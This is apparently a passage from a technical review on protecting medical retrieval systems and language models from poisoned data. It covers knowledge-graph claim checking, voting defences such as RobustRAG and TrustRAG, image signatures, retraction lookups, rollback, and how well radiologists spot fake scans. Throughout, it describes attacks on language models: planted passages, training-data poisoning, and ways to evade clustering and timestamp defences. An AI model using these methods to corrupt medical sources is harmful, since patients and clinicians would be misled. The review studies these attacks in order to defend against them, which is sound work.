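### Looking up claims in a knowledge graph

A biomedical knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of two concepts and the relation between them, such as (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes). A program can use it to check a document as follows:

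1. Split the text into individual claims.
2. Find the medical concepts in each claim and match them to concepts in the graph, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same thing.
3. Rewrite the claim as a triple.
4. Search the graph for that triple and for any that conflict with it, such as a contraindication.

The graph may support the claim, contradict it or contain nothing about it. A missing claim may be false, or it may be too new or obscure for the graph. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses* (2025) tested a method of this kind, FAITH, on answers written by language models. FAITH's scores agreed with clinicians' judgments significantly better than those of existing methods, and it can identify which claim is wrong. But its reliability depends heavily on how complete and accurate the graph is, according to the paper.

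The second step can go wrong because medical abbreviations are ambiguous. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, point out that AF can mean atrial fibrillation or afebrile (without fever), and OD means "once daily" in the UK but "right eye" in North America. A program that picks the wrong meaning will check a claim that isn't in the document.

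The third step can remove the detail that an attacker changed. If an attacker changes a dose in a guideline from 5 mg to 50 mg, the triple (drug, treats, disease) stays the same and the document passes. Catching this change requires a reference list of safe doses for each drug and patient group, and the program must also read the units correctly.

A triple can also overstate the original claim. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which sorts the claims in biomedical answers into supported, contradicted and missing, warns that passages reporting a correlation can look like support. For example, a paper may find that patients who took a certain drug had fewer strokes. If the program records this as (drug, prevents, stroke), it turns a correlation into a causal claim.

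The graph may contain planted claims, because developers often build such graphs from the medical literature. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigate whether an attacker could corrupt a graph with machine-written text. If a hospital's corpus and knowledge graph both took in new papers automatically, the same false paper could enter both, and the check would find support for the paper's claims in the graph.

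A language model can check the claims from memory, which avoids building a graph, but its knowledge may have large gaps. Artsi and colleagues describe a study that compared GPT-4 with three established drug-interaction tools on real patients' medication lists. The standard method identified 280 clinically relevant interactions, while GPT-4 identified 80. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason to keep using a maintained database for such facts.

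### A knowledge-graph test on poisoned models

The best-known test of a knowledge graph against medical poisoning is by Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), who poisoned a language model's training data rather than a retrieval corpus. According to Artsi and colleagues, making 0.001% of the training data medical misinformation increased harmful answers by 4.8% but did not change scores on standard benchmarks.

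Alber and colleagues then used biomedical knowledge graphs to screen the models' answers. Artsi and colleagues report a recall of 91.9%, a precision of 81.3% and an F1 of 85.7%. These three numbers do not fit together:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.813 × 0.919 / (0.813 + 0.919) = 0.863

If the recall and F1 are right, the precision must be about 80.3%. Either way, the screen caught roughly nine in ten harmful answers, and about one in five of the answers it flagged were harmless.

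That precision would probably be much lower on a hospital corpus, where bad entries are rarer. If half the answers in the test were harmful, the false-alarm rate was about 22.5%. If only 1% of documents were bad and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 4% of the flagged documents would be bad.

The results apply to retrieval only by analogy. A paper contains many more claims than a short answer, so there are more chances for a false alarm. It may also describe a claim in order to reject it, such as "earlier studies suggested that the drug prevents stroke, but we found no effect". A program that extracts only the first half of that sentence would flag a correct paper. Patil and colleagues also treat poisoned training data and harmful content in retrieved documents as separate risks. They recommend evaluating a system's outputs against biomedical knowledge bases. That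 is closer than screening the corpus to what Alber and colleagues did, although their study did not include answers based on planted documents.

### Voting among retrieved passages

A hospital can also compare retrieved passages with one another. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a system called RobustRAG that does this in three steps:

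1. Divide the retrieved passages into separate groups, which can contain just one passage each.
2. Have the language model answer the question from each group separately.
3. Combine the answers.

Ordinary RAG puts all the passages into the same prompt, so one planted passage can affect the whole answer, whereas in RobustRAG it can affect only its own group's answer. One version of the third step extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a false claim within a passage does not raise the count of its keywords. The model then writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again.

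Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and the right answer is no. The system retrieves five passages, each in its own group.

| Passages retrieved | Votes for "no" | Votes for "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four useful genuine, one poisoned | 4 | 1 | correct |
| Two useful genuine, three poisoned | 2 | 3 | wrong |
| One useful genuine, three that do not answer the question, one poisoned | 1 | 1 | tie |

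The last case may be common. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents do not directly contain the right answer. If each of four genuine passages independently has a 30% chance of being useful, the chance that none is useful is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and a single poisoned passage then wins the vote. There is a 41% chance that exactly one is useful, which ties the vote, and a 35% chance that two or more are useful and the right answer wins.

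Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, RobustRAG, works only if useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. They mainly tested one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, RobustRAG's accuracy without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote, provided the number of planted passages stayed within a fixed limit. RobustRAG lowered the success rates of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The researchers used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and did not test medical questions.

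This kind of proof does not work for every defence that uses voting. *RAGPart & RAGMask* explains that majority-vote guarantees apply when the votes produce a single decision, but a retriever selects several documents at once.

### TrustRAG and other ways to resolve conflicts

TrustRAG treats very close agreement between passages as suspicious. Its first stage divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and looks for a tight group with a lot of shared wording. If three of five retrieved passages were poisoned and came from the same template, it might remove all three, even though they would win a majority vote. An attacker could avoid this by writing each passage independently.

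TrustRAG handles a lone poisoned passage in its second stage. The language model first generates information about the question from its training alone. It then compares this with the retrieved passages, groups the consistent information and discards what conflicts. Finally, it selects either its own information or the passages as the basis for its answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested these defences on general-knowledge questions with one passage planted using PoisonedRAG. The table gives results in percent for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. The "attacker's answer" columns show how often the model gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

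| Defence | HotpotQA: correct, clean | HotpotQA: correct, attacked | HotpotQA: attacker's answer | Natural Questions: correct, clean | Natural Questions: correct, attacked | Natural Questions: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 57 | – | – | 70 | – | – |
| Ordinary RAG | 78 | 28 | 68 | 69 | 42 | 51 |
| RobustRAG | 54 | 51 | 27 | 57 | 54 | 9 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 74 | 38 | 54 | 66 | 46 | 40 |
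| TrustRAG, both stages | 78 | 74 | 13 | 69 | 67 | 11 |

RobustRAG lost much of the benefit of retrieval. On HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from more than one passage, its accuracy without an attack was 54%, slightly below the score without retrieval. A doctor's question can also require more than one passage, such as one that gives the usual dose of a drug and another that explains how to adjust it for kidney disease. Putting several passages in each group would help but leave fewer groups to vote.

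TrustRAG was much more accurate, mainly because of its second stage. On Natural Questions, however, the model answered 70% correctly without retrieval, so a defence that relies on the model's own knowledge has an advantage. The HotpotQA results are better evidence that TrustRAG also uses the passages, since it scored 74% under attack and the model scored 57% without retrieval.

Comparing passages can also remove genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym tested several such filters on four collections, one of them medical:

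| Filter | Genuine passages removed (%) | Time per query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing passages that contradict others | 42.0 | 7.26 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4 | 0.13 |
| RAGDefender | 5.7 | 0.02 |

The contradiction filter looks for the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another. At its false-alarm rate, it would remove about two of every five genuine passages. False-alarm rates vary widely by collection, and TrustRAG's first stage removed only 1.4% of genuine passages in the original medical test. Of 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed, 12 did not report a false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice.

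Later defences compare documents at different points in the system. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) first clusters documents across the corpus and removes those too close to a cluster's centre. It then checks for remaining conflicts when the model answers. In a hospital, the first step could remove routine reports on normal X-rays, since radiologists often word them almost identically.

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) keeps the retrieved documents in one prompt but restricts how one document can affect the model's processing of the next. This offers some of RobustRAG's isolation without requiring separate answers. The paper also considers attacks that use a single planted document.

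*RAGuard* (2026), a different system from the perplexity detector of the same name, is one of the few to include medical material. Its evaluation uses NFCorpus, a medical and scientific search collection, with five passages per query. It covers fabricated facts but excludes hidden instructions and attempts to crowd out relevant passages with irrelevant ones, so a hospital would need separate defences against both.

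### A true finding that contradicts the older literature

Suppose a large new trial shows that a drug that doctors have long given after heart attacks increases the risk of death. The trial is sound, but the paper reporting it contradicts most of the corpus.

Comparing an image with its report doesn't help here, because the claim doesn't come from an image. If the new finding were a visible sign on X-rays, the check could still work, since it doesn't depend on agreement with older papers. But a model trained before the discovery might not recognise the sign and could wrongly report a conflict.

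A knowledge graph that still lists the drug as a treatment would contradict the new paper. If the hospital automatically removed entries that contradict the graph, it would keep recommending the drug until someone updated the graph. Removing entries whose findings are missing from the graph would be even worse, because almost every new finding is missing at first.

In a five-passage vote, the new trial would lose four to one. Four genuine passages would outvote one poisoned passage by the same margin, so the rule that stops the attack also rejects the trial. TrustRAG's second stage could add to the problem, because the language model probably learned from the same older papers, and its own knowledge is then not independent of them.

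The four older passages may not be independent either. If they all cite the same early study, they are one piece of evidence repeated four times, and counting votes by original study would make the result one to one. This could have mattered for the COPD trial with the swapped groups, where several articles repeating the 2018 result might have outvoted its correction.

Giving more weight to recent passages would help the new trial, but attacks such as CorruptRAG already exploit that rule. Kumar and Sahaym describe another attack that adds timestamps and signs of authority. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues do not treat timestamps as reliable.

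Searching for more evidence may work better than counting the passages already retrieved. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) warns that repeating the same question can retrieve more copies of a planted claim. In the heart-attack example, it could also retrieve more of the older papers. The system instead picks an unresolved fact that one of the possible answers depends on, then searches for a record that would help decide between the answers. For the new trial, that could be a trial registry entry or a second study that reports deaths among patients who took the drug. This works only if an attacker has not also planted that record, so the hospital needs to know where it came from.

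## Provenance records and retraction notices

A provenance record lists who made an entry, when and from what, in a form that the hospital can check. A scan can carry a digital signature, and a paper usually has an identifier that the hospital can look up in databases of publications and retractions. The hospital needs these records because it can't tell where an entry came from by its pixels or wording alone. The same generated X-ray can be a declared teaching image or a false record of a patient's scan.

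### How a digital signature works

A scanner can sign each image as it creates it, and the hospital can check the signature before adding the image to the corpus:

1. The scanner computes a cryptographic hash of the image.
2. It combines the hash with its private key, a secret number, to produce the signature, which travels with the file.
3. At intake, the hospital computes the hash again from the file it received.
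4. It uses the scanner's public key, which anyone may know, to recover the original hash from the signature. If the two hashes match, the image has not changed.

In RSA, a widely used method, the signature s of a hash h and the check at intake are:

s = hᵈ mod n

h = sᵉ mod n

Here d is the private key, e and n form the public key, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. In a toy example, n = 33, d = 7, e = 3 and the hash is 4. The scanner computes 4⁷ = 16,384, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The hospital computes 16³ = 4,096, and the remainder, 4, matches the hash. If an attacker adds a nodule and the hash changes to 5, the check fails. A perceptual hash would probably miss the same nodule.

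The attacker would need d to sign the altered image. Anyone can work out d here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but in real keys n has hundreds of digits, and no one has a practical way to split it with today's computers.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the signer was honest or that the report is right. A signature on the 2018 COPD trial paper would have been valid even though the paper had the groups swapped.

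A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack* mentions an attack that added lung nodules to CT images in transit. A signature made in the scanner would expose the change. If the archive signed the images on arrival instead, the altered scan would get a valid signature.

### Signatures in DICOM

The DICOM format has included signatures for years. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) describes the basic method, in which software hashes selected data and encrypts the hash with a private RSA key. According to the 2024 edition, the "Creator" signature is a lifetime check that the pixels have not changed since the image was created. For an "Authorization" signature, the system identifies a technician or physician, for example by a login or smart card. The 2022 edition also describes signatures for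 structured reports.

In DICOM, reports and images have separate signatures. If an attacker pairs one patient's signed X-ray with another patient's signed report, both signatures are still valid. To detect the swap, the hospital has to check that both files refer to the same examination, or sign another record that contains the hashes of both files.

Ordinary processing can also break a signature. LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures* explains that the signer chooses which parts of the file the signature covers, and the check fails if any of them changes or disappears. Removing patient details could therefore invalidate a signature that covers them. Converting a scan to JPEG for the corpus changes the pixel data, so the original signature no longer matches the new file.

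The 2026 edition still permits the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have shown how to construct two different files with the same hash under either function, so an attacker who prepared both files could have the harmless one signed and then substitute the other. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding modern algorithms while keeping compatibility with older systems, but the weakness would remain wherever hospitals kept accepting the old algorithms.

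Few hospitals seem to use these signatures. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging*, which covers the archives where hospitals store scans (PACS), reports that many available protections are not in common use. An expert in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding hacked DICOM images* blames manufacturers for not building them in. The expert interviewed by Healthcare Innovation says that managing the keys and certificates is complex and takes a lot of work. These are expert opinions rather than counts of hospitals, and current practice may differ.

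The technology for digitally signing medical images is available. *Click here to sign* (Batchelor, 2001) described a hospital department that had tested digital signatures with its image archive for two years. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents code for the Creator signature in a free, open-source DICOM toolkit.

### C2PA Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the specification for Content Credentials, a more general system for photographs, video and other media. A credential is a signed list of statements about a file, such as which camera or AI model made it and what edits followed, together with a hash that ties the list to the file. ISO's draft JPEG Trust standard also uses content hashes, signatures and timestamps, and has an annex on its relationship to Content Credentials.

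Content Credentials could help a hospital recognise synthetic images that the generator labels as synthetic when it creates them. They give little protection against an attacker, who can remove them by taking a screenshot, so the origin of an image without credentials is unknown. Published evidence that hospitals attach Content Credentials to their scans is hard to find, though some may do so.

### The registry experiment

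Shahriyar and colleagues built a small registry that records separately whether each X-ray passed a quality check, whether a classifier flagged it as synthetic, and whether an outside record supports the claim that it came from a real examination. The registry marks that claim as verified, unsupported or unknown. It also stores the declared purpose, either a clinical record or training material.

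The registry checks signed acquisition records tied to the exact hash of a file. It also accepts signed receipts that link a derived file, such as a resized copy, to its original. These receipts let the registry verify a file even after conversion breaks its original signature, as long as the hospital trusts whoever issued the receipt.

Shahriyar and colleagues made 24 variants of 8 X-rays by changing the declared purpose and whether a valid acquisition record was present, without altering the pixels. They ran every variant under three intake policies, which gave 72 decisions. The policy that used only the registry rejected every unsupported clinical claim and admitted declared synthetic images for training. It also accepted all four verified genuine examinations. When they added the quality check and the synthetic-image classifier, only two of the four were accepted, while the decisions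 on declared synthetic images did not change.

The experiment mainly confirms that the software follows its rules. The researchers decided in advance which claims had support, so rejecting every unsupported one does not show how the registry would perform with a stolen key or a dishonest signer. Four examinations are too few to estimate a loss rate. In the larger test, the two pixel checks together rejected 28.8% of genuine X-rays. At that rate, a random set of four would lose two or more about a third of the time, so the result from the four examinations is unsurprising.

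They also tested what happens when one repository copies images from another. A permissive importer accepted the verification status in the incoming file without checking it. A safe importer recomputed each hash and marked the image as unknown if the record was missing or did not match. For example, if a hospital used a permissive importer to download a public dataset with a "verified" column, anyone who could edit that column could mark a generated X-ray as a verified examination.

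Most older scans in a hospital archive would have unknown provenance because no one signed them. The hospital could sign the whole archive today, but those signatures would only prove that the scans had not changed after signing.

### Looking up retractions

Journals rarely sign papers in a way that software could verify, but they do publish notices when they retract them. The Retraction Watch database and Crossref, which registers many papers' permanent identifiers (DOIs), both collect these notices. A program can look up each paper's DOI when the paper enters the corpus and again at regular intervals, since a notice may come years later. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* recommends that AI tools consult several retraction sources and date the information they use.

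This lookup would have flagged the 2018 COPD paper, but only after *JAMA* retracted it. It can also miss a copy saved without its DOI, or an earlier preprint with a different DOI.

Notices can lag far behind known problems. An audit of medical papers found 4,046 references to nonexistent studies in 2,810 papers, according to NDTV's *Thousands of medical papers found citing studies that never existed*. At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded in 98.4% of the cases, as The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports. A hospital that checked only for notices would see no warning on about 2,765 of these papers, though an invented reference does not make a paper's findings false.

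### Retracted papers in AI answers

A hospital cannot rely on the language model to identify retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention. The best model identified 29 of them (18%) as retracted and the worst 19 (12%). About 0.1% of the answers on full-text articles that had not been retracted falsely claimed a retraction. Asking the models to find errors instead did not help, because they reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles.

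Tools that search the literature do better, but not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles, 13 of them medical. For each article, they asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant papers, summarize the article, say whether it had been retracted, and give the reason. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, did not answer all five correctly for any article.

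The first two questions are closest to ordinary clinical use because the user does not mention the retracted article. Depending on the tool, between 2 and 8 of the 15 articles still appeared in the answers without a warning. Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health care. It did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles. The tests ran in mid-2025, so newer versions may behave differently.

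In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. The table follows their summary of the results.

| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned a retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

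The questions led directly to retracted papers, so the first column overstates how often an ordinary question would retrieve one. Naming the paper with a warning would be a good answer. Omitting the warning is the more serious failure, and Grok 3 did this in 37 of 69 cases. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it usually invented a reference instead, so the low count is not evidence of caution.

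*MIT Technology Review* tested research tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the article, which beSpacific reposted, Elicit referenced 5 of them, Perplexity 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA 17. The differences may partly reflect how each tool treats retractions. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay suspects that some tools rank retracted papers much lower, while Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude them.

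*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for comparing systems:

Rₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If an answer supports its claims with ten citations and two of them are to retracted papers, with no warning, Rₐ is 0.8. The denominator is at least 1, so an answer without citations scores 1. Nearly every system would score close to 1 on most questions, because they involve few retracted papers. The paper therefore describes the score as most informative for contested topics and fields prone to fraud.

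### Journal identity and paper mills

A hospital can also restrict its corpus to journals it trusts. This would have kept out the bixonimania preprints, along with every genuine preprint, but it would have admitted the COPD paper.

A journal's name is also weak protection against paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated research papers to people who want publications. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumed genuine ones. They used it to screen 2.6 million cancer papers in PubMed. The model flagged 261,245 (9.87%), and the number rose over time even in the 10% of journals with the highest impact factors. Only 2,270 papers in the same collection had been retracted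 with a paper-mill tag, fewer than one for every hundred flagged.

A flag means only that a paper's wording resembles that of known paper-mill articles. The model was 91% accurate in testing. If it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers, up to about 132,000 of the flags would be false alarms. The genuine examples came largely from four leading journals and from Nordic and Taiwanese institutions, so the model may also have learned differences in style between countries and journals. It flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, and a hospital that removed all of those flagged papers could lose many genuine ones.

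No study appears to have counted how often paper-mill articles that journals have not retracted turn up in the answers of medical AI systems.

### Snapshots and rollback

When a journal retracts a paper or a hospital discovers a planted X-ray, the entry may already have influenced many answers. Deleting it protects only future ones. To find the earlier ones, the system must have kept records from the start:

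1. Give every entry a permanent number and a hash, and save dated snapshots of the corpus.
2. For each answer, record the time, the snapshot, the model version and the entries in the top-k.
3. When an entry turns out to be bad, remove it from the corpus, along with its embedding and any stored answers or summaries based on it.
4. Search the records for answers that had the entry in their top-k, and run those questions again without it.
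5. Where the answer changes in a way that matters, tell the doctor who received it.

Suppose a hospital's system answers 2,000 questions a day, and a poisoned report stays in the corpus for 30 days and appears in the top five search results for 0.5% of questions. The records would point to 300 of the 60,000 answers. Language models can word the same answer differently each time, so the hospital would need to compare the answers' medical content rather than their wording.

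Patil and colleagues recommend part of this record-keeping for studies of clinical language models. They want reports to state the model version and retrieval sources. When a company keeps changing its model, they want researchers to preserve transcripts or a frozen sample of its answers.

Zuo and colleagues recommend restoring an earlier copy of the whole corpus, which is quicker but also removes good entries. If a corpus takes in all 2,700 new PubMed articles a day, going back 30 days would remove about 81,000 articles. It could also bring back papers the hospital had deleted after a retraction, so the program would have to repeat the retraction search immediately. A full restore makes most sense when the hospital knows when an attack began but not which entries are bad.

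A bad entry can also introduce errors into later entries. In a system that drafts radiology conclusions from past reports, a poisoned report could influence a draft, a radiologist could sign it, and the archive could file it as a new entry. Deleting the original would leave the error in the new entry. If the system also recorded which reports each draft drew on, a program could use lineage receipts to trace the links from one entry to the next. If the bad entry was in the reference set for an out-of-distribution filter or a detector's threshold, the hospital would also have to recalculate that filter or threshold.

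This procedure cannot undo training. Labenbacher and colleagues point out that no one can remove retracted information from a model that has already learned it, and they recommend checking the model's answers instead. A hospital that trained its language model on the corpus would therefore also need to keep the earlier version of the model. No published study appears to have tested how completely a medical retrieval system can trace and withdraw the effects of a bad entry.

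## How well human reviewers recognise injected content

When a hospital holds a suspicious entry for review, a person has to decide whether to let it into the corpus. Researchers have tested how well people recognise generated X-rays, edited CT scans and false reports. In most of these tests, readers saw only the image or text, whereas a hospital's reviewer can often check where an entry came from.

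### Generated X-rays

In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (2026), Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The radiologists first rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that GPT-4o had generated half of them. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated. Once all the radiologists knew this, they sorted the images into real and generated with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

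The first percentage is the share of radiologists who became suspicious, and the second is the share of images they sorted correctly, so the two are not a before-and-after comparison. The effect of the warning is unknown because the abstract gives no accuracy for the first phase. But ten of the 17 radiologists did not report any fakes in a set that was half fake, probably because they were concentrating on something else.

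*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the study's journal, reports that individual radiologists' accuracy in detecting deepfake X-rays ranged from 58% to 92%. Accuracy did not correlate with years of experience, but bone and joint specialists did better than other radiologists. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by the diffusion model RoentGen, average accuracy was 70%.

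The researchers gave the same task to four AI models. On the GPT-4o images, GPT-4o was 85% accurate and GPT-5 was 83% accurate, but Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only 59% and 56% accurate. The two best models came from the company whose model had made the images, and a hospital will rarely know which generator an attacker used. On the RoentGen images, the four models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%.

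A larger group of readers did about as well. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that Cronshaw and Williams showed 20 generated and 10 real images to 182 radiologists, who correctly identified 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the real ones. Neither experience nor familiarity with AI made a measurable difference. Radiologists with a relevant specialism did slightly better, at 80.7% compared with 76.9%. Only 24% of readers recognised the most convincing fake, a CT scan of the head.

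In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists looked at 320 real X-rays with signs of disease and 1,280 generated ones, one at a time. They knew the patient's age, sex and main finding but not how many images were generated. They recognised 45.0% of the generated images and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for generated images.

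The radiologists correctly identified 45.0% of the generated images and 92.4% of the real ones. The average of these two accuracies is 68.7%, close to the 70% and 75% in the study by Tordjman and colleagues. The low detection rate is therefore partly due to the radiologists' caution about labelling images as generated. They labelled only 38% of the images that way, although 80% were generated.

How the image was made mattered more. The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the X-rays that the models generated from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a description and a real, normal X-ray to which the model added disease. Wang and colleagues suggest that the real image supplies believable anatomy, contrast and noise, so the model has less to generate. An attacker who has a normal X-ray can use the same method.

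A second reader might help catch fakes, because the radiologists often disagreed. For the X-rays based on a real image, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.129, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). At that level of agreement, if a hospital rejected every image that either of two readers doubted, it would catch about 54% of these fakes, compared with 34% for a single reader. It could also wrongly reject up to 15% of real images, compared with 7.6% for a single reader.

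### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In the best-known test of edited scans, *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it. In a penetration test, they also intercepted and changed scans inside a working hospital network.

Three radiologists examined 70 altered and 30 authentic scans, according to SecurityWeek. Unaware of the tampering, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and called the patient healthy in 94% of those with a tumour removed. These figures show how convincing the edits were, but they don't measure how well radiologists detect tampering, because the radiologists were reading the scans for disease and nobody had asked them to look for edits.

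After the researchers warned them about the attack, the three radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with an added tumour and 87% of those with one removed. The warning helped much more with added tumours, probably because an added tumour gives a suspicious reader something to examine, while a removed one leaves only tissue that looks normal. The study was small and used a generator from 2019, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a hospital's reviewers would do today.

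### False reports among 200 texts

Yang and colleagues asked two PhD candidates in medicine to find M3Att's poisoned reports in a pool of 200 medical texts. They repeated the test with 2, 5, 10 and 20 poisoned texts and reported the average F1 each time. F1 depends on three counts:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

The average F1 rose from 0.087 with 2 poisoned texts to 0.486 with 20. F1 usually rises when poisoned texts are more common, even if skill stays the same, so the increase does not by itself show that the readers became better at the task. For example, consider a reader who always finds half of the poisoned texts and wrongly flags about 10% of the genuine ones. With 2 poisoned texts, this reader finds 1, misses 1 and raises 20 false alarms, so F1 is 2/(2 + 1 + 20), or 0.087. With 20, the reader finds 10, misses 10 and raises about 18 false alarms, so F1 is 20/(20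 + 10 + 18), or about 0.42.

The table compares the measured results with this imaginary reader and with one who flags every text.

| Poisoned texts out of 200 | Measured F1 | Finds half, flags 10% of genuine texts | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.020 |
| 5 (2.5%) | 0.231 | 0.184 | 0.049 |
| 10 (5%) | 0.370 | 0.292 | 0.095 |
| 20 (10%) | 0.486 | 0.415 | 0.182 |

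Most of the rise in F1 would be expected even if the readers' skill had stayed constant. The readers also scored well above what they would have got by flagging every text, so they were probably not just guessing. But Yang and colleagues do not report how many injected texts the readers found or how many genuine texts they wrongly flagged, and many combinations of the two give the same F1.

Two readers are too few to estimate how well doctors in general would detect poisoned texts, and these two were students rather than practising radiologists. With only 2 poisoned texts, each reader's detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the two readers together found 2 of a possible 4, the 95% confidence interval for their combined detection rate would run from about 7% to 93%, even if all four decisions were independent.

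According to Yang and colleagues, the test used texts without images. Even an excellent doctor may be unable to tell from the text alone that the severity had been changed, so the low scores don't show how well a reviewer would do if they could also see the X-ray.

### When fakes are rare

Fakes made up 80% of the images in the test by Wang and colleagues, and half or more in the other image tests. Fakes would probably be much rarer in a hospital corpus, which causes two problems.

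First, when generated images are rare, a larger share of the rejections are wrong, as with any detector. In that test, 96% of the X-rays that the radiologists called generated really were. If only 1% of the X-rays had been generated, that figure would have been about 6% at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

The second problem is that people may also miss a larger share of fakes. Psychologists who study visual search call this the prevalence effect: when people rarely find what they are looking for, they become more inclined to decide that it isn't there. A standard model of detection shows how this could happen without any loss of skill. It assumes that real and generated images produce overlapping bell curves of suspicion, and that a reader rejects an image above some level. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is:

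d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. For the four radiologists together, d′ is −0.13 − (−1.43), or about 1.3. If they rejected images more cautiously, and wrongly rejected only 2% of real ones, the model predicts they would recognise about 23% of the fakes instead of 45%.

This is an illustration, because none of these image studies compared the same readers at different rates of fakes. Yang and colleagues varied the rate, but F1 combines misses with false alarms, so their results cannot show whether readers missed a larger share of poisoned texts when those texts were rare. Wang and colleagues warn that the high share of fakes may have affected how alert their readers were and how readily they called an image generated.

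A hospital could measure the effect by adding a few of its own fakes to the review queue and counting how many each reviewer misses. This might also keep reviewers alert, but the system would need to reliably remove the test images afterwards.

### When a detector has already given its verdict

Reviewers usually know why an entry is in the queue, so they may reject a genuine entry because a detector flagged it or accept a bad one because a detector cleared it.

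There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers follow a wrong flag when checking for injected content. The closest experiment is about diagnosis. Song and colleagues had 10 readers evaluate 100 chest imaging cases with advice from a more accurate or a less accurate language-model setup, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. The title indicates that the model's confidence and the readers' expertise affected how they worked with the advice. This makes deference plausible in a review queue too, but the experiment did not measure how often reviewers would follow a wrong flag.

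Ignoring the detector would also be a mistake. In the made-up example of 10,000 new entries, the detector flagged 585, of which 90 were bad. Suppose these are X-rays, and a reviewer judges them by eye as well as the radiologists in the test by Wang and colleagues, making errors unrelated to the detector's. The results would depend on how the reviewer used the flag:

| Reviewer | Bad entries rejected | Bad entries released | Genuine entries rejected |
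|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the flag | 90 | 0 | 495 |
| Judges only by eye | about 41 | about 49 | about 38 |

If a reviewer rejects every flagged entry, the result is the same as using the detector alone. A reviewer who judges only by eye releases most of the flagged genuine entries into the corpus, but also more than half of the flagged bad ones. About 10% of the released entries would be bad, compared with 1% of all new entries, so a flagged image that looks normal still deserves more suspicion than an unflagged one.

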